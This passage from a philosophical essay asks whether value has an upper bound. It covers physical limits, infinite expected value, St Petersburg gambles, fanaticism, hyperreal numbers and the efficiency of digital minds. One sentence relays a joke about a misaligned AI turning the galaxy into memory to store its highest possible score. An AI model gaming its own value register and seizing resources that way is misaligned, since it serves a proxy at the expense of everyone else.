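Their general cut-off would in any case exclude very little. They suggest that the strength of evidence can never exceed about 10<sup>4.3 × 10<sup>122</sup></sup> to 1, where the first number is the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe. Robert's chance is vastly greater than one in that number, and so is one in a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol). Yudkowsky considers odds of a googolplex to one far beyond any evidence a human being could receive, since the chance that a person's neurons had rearranged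 themselves to fake the evidence would always be higher. Eyes that sent the brain a million bits every second for a century would supply about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and overcoming those odds takes more than a googol. A cut-off based on human senses would thus be much stricter than one based on the visible universe, and the ceiling on value would depend on which was chosen. With the looser cut-off, a life would have to be worth something like 10<sup>4.3 × 10<sup>122</sup></sup> blueberries, which is too large a number to be useful for planning.

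A smallest probability would not be enough to capture lexical priority either. Someone who gives lives strict priority would give up any number of blueberries to add 10<sup>−90</sup> to a 50 per cent chance of saving a life, even though both probabilities are far above any reasonable cut-off. A finite scale can match that preference only if there is also a smallest difference between two probabilities.

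### What a decision-maker can represent

Such a smallest difference might come from Sandberg and Manheim's further premise that nobody can use a value or a probability in a decision without representing it physically, in a brain, in a computer or on paper. A finite store can hold only finitely many different probabilities, so two of them must be closest together. They support the premise with what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the Evolutionary Principle, that knowledge requires a causal process to create it. If a person's valuation of an outcome results from a physical computation, and the universe allows only a finite amount of computation, then some finite number is larger than any valuation anyone could reach.

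The size of that number depends on the notation. In ordinary binary, each extra bit doubles the range, so the reachable universe could store a number with about 2.5 × 10<sup>121</sup> digits. Sandberg and Manheim joke that a misaligned AI might turn the galaxy into memory to store the highest possible score in its own value register, but they doubt that anyone else would call this value. Other notations can express much larger numbers in much less space. Yudkowsky uses a system of arrows in which 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 3<sup>3</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987. Adding one more arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, which takes five symbols to write and equals a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. This is far larger than any number the reachable universe could store in binary.

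Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that compact notations exist but reply that they leave gaps. A store of n bits can distinguish only 2<sup>n</sup> numbers, so a scheme that includes a larger number has to leave out a smaller one, and it will fail at some fine comparisons. They are right about the gaps, but a person can think one good vastly better than another without being able to tell 3↑↑↑3 from 3↑↑↑3 + 1. Storage limits how many grades of value someone can distinguish, but those grades could be any distance apart.

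They also argue that Robert cannot use an infinitely small probability because he cannot conceive of one. They point out that being able to write the symbol for infinity does not mean that one understands it, and say they could find no clear defence of the opposite view. They accept that people can reason about 10<sup>−100</sup> without any feel for its size, because people know how it relates to other numbers (10<sup>−99</sup> is ten times as likely). But mathematicians also have exact rules for calculating with infinitesimals, so by that test people seem able to reason about infinitesimals too.

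Moral realists, who believe that some things are good regardless of what anyone thinks, may reject the representation premise. On one such view, value is in objects in the way that heat is, whether or not anyone has measured it. Sandberg and Manheim answer that a realist still has to make decisions. If people cannot perceive value directly, they must rely on estimates, which take up physical storage. Even if they can perceive it, they must still compare values, which takes computation.

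This fairly describes what a realist can take into consideration, but it doesn't show that value itself has the same limit. A thermometer with a two-digit display cannot show more than 99 degrees, even if the oven is hotter. The difference between value and what we can consider will matter again for goods that no human can conceive of. Realists can get a finite ceiling more directly from the finite-states argument if they accept that value depends on the physical world and that a real number can measure the value of each state. Because there are finitely many states, no state's value can exceed the largest of those numbers, whether or not anyone can store them.

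### Value that nobody can affect

All of this concerns the reachable universe, but space may continue without end beyond the horizon. If it does, and if it contains infinitely many happy people, the universe may already hold infinite value. Saving a million lives would then leave the total unchanged, and it would seem that nobody could make the world better. Sandberg and Manheim avoid this by counting only the difference a decision makes. Whatever lies beyond the horizon will be the same whichever option a person chooses, so they treat it as irrelevant.

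Sandberg and Manheim treat Boltzmann brains in the same way. These are brains, complete with thoughts and false memories, that might form by chance from random fluctuations long after the stars have burned out. If the universe lasts forever in that state, there could be infinitely many of them. Sandberg and Manheim argue that nothing anyone does now can change how many there will be or what they will experience. They allow one exception, an action that destroyed space-time, for instance by setting off the collapse of the vacuum to a lower energy. This exception matters more than they suggest, because if the brains have value and someone could cause such a collapse, infinite value would depend on whether they did. The finite limit therefore holds only if the action is impossible or the brains have no value.

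Whether people can ignore what they cannot affect also depends on their theory of value. On the total view they can, because the unaffected lives add the same amount to every option. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that they cannot on other views, including the average view, on which the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. In an example adapted from theirs, ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. One option would raise them all to 2. The other would leave them as they are and add a trillion people, each with a welfare of 1.5. The table gives the resulting averages, first if nobody else exists and then if there are also 10<sup>15</sup> distant beings whose welfare is 0 and whom neither option affects.

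| Who else exists | Average if existing lives improve | Average if new people are added |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1.495 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> beings with welfare 0 | 0.00002 | 0.0015 |

Counting the distant beings reverses the ranking of the options in the table. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the unaffected population grows, the average view comes to favour adding anyone whose welfare is above that population's average. They argue that the real unaffected population, which includes all the animals that have ever lived, is much larger than the present human one. So people beyond anyone's influence can be relevant to a decision. But the difference between the options is still finite, which is all Sandberg and Manheim need for their main conclusion.

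Another objection is that people can influence more than they can cause. Causal decision theorists think a person should choose the act with the best effects, while evidential decision theorists think they should choose the act they would be most glad to learn they had chosen. Suppose someone is deciding whether to give to charity, and an exact copy of them in a galaxy they can never reach faces the same decision. Giving will not cause the copy to give, but it is strong evidence that the copy will, so an evidential decision theorist would count both gifts. If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies, the good at stake in the decision may be infinite on this view.

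Sandberg and Manheim reply that a non-causal decision theory needs a suitable cosmology to produce infinite value, such as the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a universe, which they criticise as untestable. They add that people usually defend such decision theories by the good results of following them, so it would be "a bit perverse" to use them against ordinary reasoning about consequences.

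The reply about cosmology is too quick, because the objection does not depend on Tegmark's hypothesis. It would also hold in a single universe with the same physics everywhere, if that universe were infinitely large and varied enough to contain endless copies of each person. Sandberg and Manheim accept that space could be infinite. Doubts about evidential decision theory may not remove the problem either. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist unsure which theory is right should hedge, and should usually follow the evidential theory even while thinking the causal one much more likely, because more is at stake if the evidential theory is true. For an altruist who accepts this, the horizon no longer guarantees that the stakes are finite. They could be infinite if the universe is, and cosmologists do not know whether it is.

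## Tiny chances of enormous value

The case for a physical ceiling assumes that current physics is right about the limits, and nobody can be certain of that. One critic of Sandberg and Manheim puts the chance that it is wrong about them above 0.1 per cent, which is far too high to dismiss as negligible. The usual way to evaluate a risky option is by its expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If an option has a 0.1 per cent chance of infinite value, then

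0.001 × ∞ = ∞.

The result is the same even if the chance is one in a trillion, so someone could be almost sure that value is finite and still face infinite expected value in every decision.

### If physics is wrong

Sandberg and Manheim admit they cannot refute this objection, but they give two reasons to think infinite value unlikely. New theories usually build on old ones, as Einstein's did when it explained gravity further rather than abolishing it. Past revolutions in physics have also tended to add limits: relativity restricts how things can move, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can know about very small things. These are fair reasons to lower the probability, but they do not answer the objection, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of infinite value has infinite expected value.

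Their other reply is that people need not maximise expected value in a case like this. Someone offered either $100 for certain or a 60 per cent chance of $200 might sensibly take the $100. If the same offer came 100 times, gambling every time would have about a 97 per cent chance of earning more than always taking the $100. But nobody can repeat or hedge a bet on what the laws of physics are, so this argument for taking risks does not apply.

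That is correct about repetition, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions apply to one-off choices too. Anyone who meets them ranks gambles by expected value, on a scale that the gambles define. The third condition, which matches every intermediate outcome with an equally good gamble, also gives a better answer to the objection. Suppose an eternity of happiness is better than a million happy years. Some chance p of the eternity, with nothing otherwise, must then be as good as the million years, so the eternity is worth 1/p times as much, which is a finite number. The conditions therefore rule out infinite value, but only by also putting an upper limit on the value of finite stretches of happiness, since all of them are worth less than the eternity.

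Someone could instead drop the third condition and let any chance of infinite value outrank every finite good. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls this infinity obsession. It describes a civilisation at the limits of technology that is very confident, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. The civilisation can use its resources to build a superb finite utopia or to research infinite value. If its members were obsessed with infinity, they would probably put nearly everything into the research and continue even as success looked less likely, because they might never become completely certain that it would fail.

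Infinity obsession might change little about what people do today, since helping humanity survive and flourish is probably also the best way to reach any infinite value there is. But it would change their reasons. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the main reason not to smoke might be to live until someone discovers how to give you infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

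### The St Petersburg gamble

Expected value can be infinite even when every possible outcome is finite. In the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player receives 2<sup>n</sup> units of value. The chance of that is 2<sup>−n</sup>, so every possible prize adds one unit to the expected value:

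½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that a player of the St. Petersburg game has a three-quarters chance of winning no more than 4. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, explain why someone who values prizes in proportion to their size must still prefer the gamble to any finite sum. A shortened version that pays nothing if the first n flips are all tails is worth exactly n. The full gamble always pays at least as much and sometimes more, so it is worth more than n, whatever n is.

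A known ceiling on prizes would solve the problem. If the largest possible prize is 2<sup>k</sup>, the gamble is worth only k + 1. If the unit is one happy life and the ceiling is Bostrom's figure of about 10<sup>58</sup> digital lives, the gamble is worth about 193 lives.

The problem returns if nobody knows where the ceiling is. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a civilisation with a constant but unknown risk of extinction. If the risk is h per year, the civilisation lasts 1/h years on average. If h is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 per cent, it has a one-half chance of being between 0.5 and 1 per cent, and those cases add about 69 years to the expected lifespan. It has only a one-quarter chance of being between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent, but the civilisation would then last about twice as long, so those cases add another 69 years. Every further halving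 adds 69 more, without limit, so the expected lifespan is infinite even though the civilisation is certain to end.

### A gamble that is better than itself

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, shows that accepting that some gambles are worth more than any finite amount leads to a contradiction. The proof needs an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. The table describes a single gamble in two ways, using prizes of 1, 3, 9, 27 galaxies and so on, valued in proportion to their number.

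| Chance | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Nothing | A coin flip between nothing and 1 galaxy |
| 1/4 | 1 galaxy | A coin flip between nothing and 3 galaxies |
| 1/8 | 3 galaxies | A coin flip between nothing and 9 galaxies |
| 1/16 | 9 galaxies | A coin flip between nothing and 27 galaxies |
| … | … | … |

In every row, the gamble is better under the second description than under the first. For instance, a coin flip for 3 galaxies is worth 1.5, which is more than 1. So the gamble should be better overall under the second description. But it is the same gamble and can't be better than itself, since both descriptions give a one-half chance of nothing, a one-quarter chance of 1 galaxy, a one-eighth chance of 3, and so on.

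Matters are worse if outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Suppose a gamble offers a 1/2 chance of +1, a 1/4 chance of −3, a 1/8 chance of +9, a 1/16 chance of −27, and so on. Its terms are then

0.5 − 0.75 + 1.125 − 1.6875 + …

If we pair the terms from the beginning, every pair is negative, so the gamble looks worse than nothing. But it looks better than nothing if we leave the first term on its own and pair the rest, because the first term and all the pairs are then positive.

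Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to accept a bound on value. Some readers of his post preferred to reject gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, since the proof does not work without them. No such gambles exist if physics allows only finitely many states. But a person who is unsure about physics, or about the extinction risk in Ord's example, already faces one, so refusing to consider these gambles would mean ignoring what that person actually believes.

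Russell and Isaacs reach a similar result with the example of Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount. She owns a St Petersburg ticket, and a stranger across town offers her an equivalent ticket plus $100 for it. The trip costs $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, and she could have known this before she left.

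Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to some question, it is at least as good overall, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. They argue that the standard reasons for accepting the principle for finitely many answers apply equally to infinitely many.

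If values are ordinary real numbers, the principle rules out unbounded value functions. It does not rule out infinite value altogether. A person could consistently think a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, so that any increase in the chance of the aquarium outranks any chance of the park. The principle allows a short list of goods with this kind of lexical priority, but it rules out an endless series of outcomes in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, such as a series of better and better galaxies.

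*Utility need not be bounded*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, traces the bound to how the usual axioms handle infinite games, and proposes a revision that permits unbounded values. The question is how far to extend rules that work well for ordinary gambles. Lin's wasted $50 is a good reason to extend them, because her mistake looks just like the ones those rules prevent.

### Ten times the prize at a slightly lower chance

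Bounded values have a serious drawback of their own. Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This seems an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, a thousand with probability 0.999<sup>3</sup>, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 693 trades, the ticket is more likely to fail than to work. After 50,000, it promises 10<sup>50,000</sup> happy years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

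Beckstead and Thomas think all three possible responses are unattractive. A reckless person makes every trade and so gives up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something better. A timid person at some point refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of winning, however much larger the prize becomes. A third person thinks that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is no better than the first. This person rejects transitivity, the rule that a chain of improvements must end with something better than it began with.

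Many philosophers call the reckless attitude fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson defends it by arguing that the alternatives are worse. He says that anyone who avoids it must either reject some trade like the devil's or give up transitivity, and must also let distant events they cannot affect influence their choices.

A bounded view leads to timidity. On the toy bounded view, each further galaxy closes half of the remaining gap to the maximum value. Suppose the devil starts by guaranteeing one galaxy, worth 50 per cent of the maximum. The first offer, ten galaxies with probability 0.999, is worth 99.80 per cent, so it is a good trade. The second, a hundred galaxies with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, is worth very slightly less than the first, as is every later offer, so the person stops after one trade. A higher bound would allow more trades, but no bound would allow all of them.

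### The price of a bound

A person already near the top of a bounded scale becomes extremely cautious. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin-flip gambles. In the first, heads brings 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10<sup>80</sup> years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. The second seems far better, since it risks only one more second of misery for 10<sup>70</sup> times as much happiness.

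A bound reverses this. Suppose that every hundred million happy years closes half of the remaining gap to the maximum. After the first 10<sup>10</sup> years, only 2<sup>−100</sup> of the original gap is left, or about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>, and all later years together can add no more than that. If a second of misery subtracts as much value as the first second of happiness adds, it subtracts about 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup> of the original gap. That single second outweighs the extra happiness by a factor of more than 100 trillion, so the first gamble is better.

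People may judge such a case poorly. Russell and Isaacs mention an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would to save 2,000. If people cannot intuitively distinguish those numbers, their intuitions about 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>80</sup> deserve little trust. But the same doubt applies to the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, which also involves numbers nobody can picture.

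The bound also makes the value of an act depend on what exists elsewhere, a problem the average view shares. On the toy view, a flourishing galaxy adds half of the maximum value if nothing else exists, but only about 0.05 per cent of the maximum if ten others already flourish beyond the horizon. Beckstead and Thomas find it hard to believe that good fortune in remote galaxies could make it unimportant to help hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty.

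A view that puts a limit on value can still favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot rule out that the records are fake and the past was terrible. Suppose a good past is worth ten galaxies on the toy view, a bad past is worth nothing, and there is a 99 per cent chance that the records are genuine. One policy adds a galaxy's worth of good if the records are genuine. Another adds a tenth as much, and only if they are fake. The first policy has an expected value of about 0.05 per cent of the maximum, and the second about 0.07 per cent. On this view, the utopians should pick the second policy even though it will probably do nothing, because it pays off if the world is far from the maximum.

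Another way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities, as Sandberg and Manheim propose with their smallest meaningful probability. The simplest version fails because any outcome, described in enough detail, is improbable. Ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a chance below the cut-off, and a person who ignored them all would give the ten years no value. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring only the best and worst tails of a gamble, except to break ties. Even then, if a chance of 10<sup>80</sup> lives fell just below the cut-off, it would be no better than a chance of one life just above it. If the cut-off were 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize would still be better than any guaranteed prize.

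### Sums that never end

Everything described so far could arise with finite outcomes. If the world might contain infinite value, it becomes difficult to compare even outcomes that are certain, as Bostrom described in *Infinite Ethics*. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, also raise the worry that finite acts cannot change an infinite total. Sandberg and Manheim count only the difference an act makes, which answers this worry when the difference is finite but does not help in choosing between two endless futures. For example, one unit of welfare a year forever and two units a year forever both add up to infinity, although the second is better every year.

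Ord proposes to use the hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite quantities. Each hyperreal number corresponds to an endless list of ordinary numbers. To value an endless future, write down its total welfare after one year, two years, three years and so on:

- one unit a year gives 1, 2, 3, …, which Ord calls ω;
- two units a year gives 2, 4, 6, …, or 2ω;
- one unit a year after an empty first year gives 0, 1, 2, …, or ω − 1.

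One future is better than another if its running total of value is higher from some year onwards. Under this method, doubling an infinite good makes it better, and losing a single unit makes it worse. A 50 per cent chance of an infinite value ω is worth ω/2, whereas with ordinary infinity the chance would be worth as much as the certainty.

Ord applies this to Dyson's plan to think for ever, in which a civilisation hibernates for longer and longer periods. Its active years become so rare that their total may be only about log ω. That total is infinite, but an infinitely small fraction of what the civilisation would achieve by flourishing all the time.

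The method has difficulties, most of which Ord acknowledges. If a future is worth 1, 2, 3, … in successive years, starting it one year late lowers its value by ω, an infinite amount. Adding up value across infinite space requires a starting point, which physics does not determine. If good and bad years alternate and grow, as in 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whether the total is positive or negative can depend on an arbitrary choice in constructing the numbers. Some conflicts would remain whatever numbers people used. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, find that when there are infinitely many people, two very plausible principles can conflict: that what is better for everyone is better overall, and that what is sure to turn out better is better.

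Hyperreal numbers also do little to solve the problem of tiny chances. The expected value of the St Petersburg gamble is ω if added up flip by flip, but only about log<sub>2</sub> ω if added up by size of prize. Either way, anyone who traded a guaranteed good of that infinite value for a ticket would be certain to regret it, because the prize is always finite. Hyperreals don't make Christiano's contradiction easier to escape, because the table above depends only on some prizes being better than others. Ord accepts that the theory is fanatical, because any ordinary probability of ω, however small, beats every finite good. He suspects that the remedy is a limit on what morality can demand, so that choosing the long shot might be better but would not be required.

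### Choosing without a bound

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to reach that permissive result without bounding value or requiring anyone to maximise expected value. Tarsney's rule is never to choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one level.

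This rule seems at first too weak to be useful. For example, it can't rank one unit of value for certain against a coin flip between three units and nothing. The certain option gives a better chance of getting at least one unit, but the flip gives a better chance of getting at least three, so neither dominates.

But people who care about the total value in the world do not know how much there is already, and this background uncertainty can break the deadlock. Let P be the chance that the rest of the world has a value below some very low level L, and suppose that this chance falls by 10 per cent for each unit further down. If a person takes the certain unit, the total ends up below L only if the rest of the world is below L − 1, which has a chance of 0.9P. With the coin flip, the chance is P if the person wins nothing and 0.9<sup>3</sup>P, or about 0.73P, if they win three:

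½ · P + ½ · 0.73P ≈ 0.86P.

Taking the gamble is less likely to leave the world's value below L than taking the certain unit. If the uncertainty has the same shape at the top of the range, the gamble does better at every level, and Tarsney's rule requires choosing it.

A one-in-a-billion chance of 1.5 billion units has the same expected value as the coin flip, but it leaves the chance of falling below L at almost exactly P, which is worse than 0.9P. The long shot therefore does not dominate, and a person may decline it. The rule thus requires people to take many sensible risks but leaves extreme ones optional.

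This matters for real decisions. Tarsney quotes a calculation by Bostrom that starts from a possible 10<sup>52</sup> future lives and gives that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would then save, in expectation,

10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives.

Bostrom's figure is equivalent to 10<sup>20</sup>, which is too low. A person who maximises expected value must prefer this tiny chance of enormous value to saving everyone alive today. Someone who follows Tarsney's rule may choose either if their background uncertainty is not too great.

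The rule's results depend on the shape of that uncertainty. With a bell curve, the chance of very low values falls away faster and faster, so at a low enough level the certain unit always does better and the coin flip no longer dominates. The rule also leaves most hard choices open, because it permits people to be fanatics but does not require it.

### A limit on goodness or on the numbers

All of these results concern choices between gambles, and they may not limit how good a world could be. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish the value of an outcome from its utility, the number a person uses to weigh it against risks. Utility could level off while value continued to grow. For example, suppose a world with x flourishing galaxies has a utility of x/(x + 1). One galaxy scores 0.5, nine score 0.9 and ninety-nine score 0.99. Adding galaxies always raises the utility, but it never reaches 1. Someone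 could use these scores for every gamble and still believe that ninety-nine galaxies contain ninety-nine times as much good as one. The bound on their utilities would reflect extreme caution about risk rather than a limit on value.

That position requires a way to measure goodness without gambles. On the scale set out earlier, "ninety-nine times as good" is a claim about which gambles are equally good, so a bound on the numbers is a bound on value, and the theorems give a principled reason to accept one. A defender of the linear view can reply that ninety-nine galaxies of equally happy people plainly contain ninety-nine times as much happiness as one, whatever anyone would risk for them. The theorems don't refute this reply, because they show only that a rational chooser cannot use such totals directly in every possible gamble.

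The theorems also do not show where a bound lies, and a high one would change very little. If the bound were 10<sup>58</sup> happy lives and value grew in proportion to lives up to that point, a 10<sup>−50</sup> chance of reaching it would be worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives. Someone who held this view would let ten million people die for that chance. In practice they would be hard to distinguish from a fanatic, even though they would not meet the definition.

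Finally, a person may be unsure whether value has a bound at all. Many philosophers would treat this like any other uncertainty and average the competing theories. Suppose someone gives 99 per cent of the weight to a bounded view and 1 per cent to a linear one:

v = 0.99 · v<sub>bounded</sub> + 0.01 · v<sub>linear</sub>.

The first term levels off and the second does not, so the average has no bound. Beckstead and Thomas show that on this approach, giving any weight to a fanatical theory makes a person fanatical. A small doubt about ethics is therefore enough to raise the same objection that a small doubt about physics did. Sandberg and Manheim suggest replacing the average with a kind of bargaining between theories, designed so that no single theory can determine the decision. Another option is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. Both avoid fanaticism by limiting the influence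 of unlikely theories, however much they imply is at stake.

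## How much good a unit of resources can produce

A limit on matter and energy limits value only if there is also a limit on how much good each joule or kilogram can produce. The estimate of 3 × 10<sup>58</sup> digital lives from the starlight within reach does not specify how good those lives would be. If each were a thousand times as good as an ordinary human life, the same starlight would produce a thousand times as much value as it would with ordinary lives. Physicists can estimate how many joules are within reach, but how much good each joule can produce depends on what has value and what kinds of mind are possible.

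### The utility monster

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that always gains far more happiness from a resource than others lose by giving it up. Anyone trying to maximise total happiness would apparently have to sacrifice everybody else to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but it also describes a being that would produce enormous value from few resources. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a single life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. He pointed out that a large enough population has a similar effect, and that millions of lives are easy to imagine.

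*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that digital minds could become utility monsters in both ways. It uses the term "super-beneficiary" instead, for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. It lists nine routes to becoming one: easy copying, a low cost of living, speed, more time in pleasant states, more intense pleasures, preferences that are easy to satisfy, stronger preferences, more goods such as knowledge and friendship, and a better size of mind.

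A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that copying makes digital minds more numerous without making any of them better at using resources. That is right about individuals, but copying can still raise the total welfare that a given stock of resources produces, because a copied mind starts as an adult and doesn't need twenty years of raising. Needing less energy to live has a similar effect. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical cases, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would keep ten digital minds going for a year, which is 120 times as much life from the same energy.

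Digital minds might also enjoy their lives more. Evolution shaped human pleasure to promote reproduction, so the pleasure of eating depends on hunger, and boredom and tolerance weaken most other pleasures. Engineers could design digital minds without these limits. They might also create pleasures more intense than any human has felt. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as many, so selection pressure was stronger for extreme pains than for extreme pleasures. Engineers could make the best pleasures as intense as the worst pains. This explains why human pleasure might fall short of what is possible, but not by how much.

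The best size for a mind depends on whether welfare grows faster or slower than cost. Suppose that a mind costing c units of resources has a welfare of c<sup>a</sup>. A budget of R units pays for R/c such minds, so the total is

(R / c) · c<sup>a</sup> = R · c<sup>a − 1</sup>.

Suppose a mind's welfare is proportional to the resources it uses raised to the power a. If a is ½, a mind that uses 100 times the resources has only 10 times the welfare, so 100 small minds have ten times as much in total as one large one. Total welfare would then be highest with vast numbers of the smallest minds that have any welfare. If a is above 1, it would be highest with a few giant minds. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be best. If a stayed above 1 at every size, a single mind that used everything would be best, and value would grow faster than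 resources. The speed of light makes this unlikely, because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and a mind that large could hardly think as one.

### A gain of a million, or none

The possible gains look largest when they multiply. As an illustration, take a digital mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, costs a hundredth as much to keep going for a calendar year as a human being, and has pleasures ten times as intense. Its welfare per unit of resources would be

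1,000 × 100 × 10 = 1,000,000

times that of a human. None of the three numbers is a forecast. Shulman and Bostrom do think that minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than people, since computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire.

However, a mind needs more resources to run faster. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human range. If a mind running at human speed uses a hundredth of the resources a human does, then at 1,000 times that speed it uses ten times as much as a human. The extra resources cancel the benefit of the extra speed, and the gain falls to 1,000. Running faster would let a mind fit more life into each year, but a fixed supply of energy would not support more life in total.

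In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen argues that an experience does not contribute more to welfare just because it feels longer. On one theory, time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up relative to outside events, as drivers report after losing control of a car. But the speed of someone's other thoughts does not seem to make a pain any worse in itself. On another theory, experience is a series of separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. Mogensen replies that a longer pain would still be worse for a mind whose experience was continuous and had no frames.

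More frames might matter if people were briefly unconscious between them, since a faster mind could fill those gaps with experience. But this would help only until the gaps were full. If each frame lasted 10 milliseconds and each gap 40, speed could increase the amount of experience by at most a factor of five.

The best argument for counting subjective time is a thought experiment that Mogensen also discusses. Tiny probes record all the activity in Simone's brain from birth to death, and computers later replay her life at different speeds. One replay takes decades and another less than an hour, but both contain the same thoughts and feelings in the same order. Most people would say that these lives are equally good as far as experience goes. Mogensen disagrees, but that view is hard to accept because it implies that an 80-year life replayed in an hour would contain about a 700,000th of the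 original pleasure, even though no experience is left out. Still, nobody has a satisfactory account of subjective time, and the claim that running minds faster produces more value per hour depends on one.

The table shows what happens to the illustration under each combination of assumptions.

| Running cost per calendar year | Time that counts | Gain over a human |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of a human's, at full speed | Subjective | 1,000,000 |
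| A hundredth of a human's, at full speed | Clock | 1,000 |
| A hundredth at human speed, rising in proportion to speed | Subjective | 1,000 |
| A hundredth at human speed, rising in proportion to speed | Clock | 1 |

In the last row, the mind has ten times the pleasure of a human and uses ten times the resources. If the duration of pleasure is measured in clock time and energy use rises with speed, running happy minds as slowly as possible produces the most pleasure per joule.

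### What people say about their best experiences

The illustration assumed that one mind's pleasures could be ten times as intense as another's. The only direct evidence about such ratios comes from human beings. Forethought argues that the value of experiences has a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme cases are common enough to account for much of the total, as with wealth or city size. It quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If he meant five seconds, the ratio is about 60 million to one. Forethought adds that both men were probably exaggerating and doubts that either would have made the trade.

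*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) proposes that the strongest human pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. To test this, researchers ran a small survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for online tasks. They asked 110 people about the most and second most intense pleasures and pains they could remember, and how many times as intense the first was as the second. They discarded 13 responses that seemed to come from bots, which left 97. The median answer was two, for both pleasure and pain. Removing ambiguous or inconsistent answers left 77 for each question, and at least three-quarters of these gave a ratio of 1.5 or more.

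Reaching a factor of 100 from there requires some extrapolation. Seven doublings would be enough, since 2<sup>7</sup> is 128, and a person's mildest and strongest pleasures seem likely to be at least seven doublings apart. But the survey did not ask about mild experiences, and in a fat-tailed distribution the gap at the very top is usually wider than the gaps below it.

The researchers also simulated people whose experiences followed either a bell curve or a lognormal curve, which has a fatter tail. The lognormal curve matched the survey better. But they rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the comparison tested the shape of the distribution, not the size of the ratios.

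The answers may be unreliable. The same people had rated each experience on a slider from 0 to 10, and more than 85 per cent described a larger ratio than their ratings implied. Someone might rate two pleasures at 9 and 8, then call the first twice as intense. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* suggests that people run out of room at the top of the scale. They may equally have exaggerated when asked for a ratio, or found ratios difficult, and the survey cannot distinguish these explanations. Memory is another problem, because a person who clearly recalls their best experience may choose their second best almost at random from a dozen others.

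Even so, the survey has some bearing on efficiency, because a human brain uses about 20 watts whether a person is bored or ecstatic. If one experience really is a hundred times as good as another, the value per joule differs by about the same factor. But neither the survey nor the testimony shows what other minds could feel. Russell and Dostoevsky had nearly the same kind of brain, and the range of experience found in human lives could be most of what is possible or a tiny part of it.

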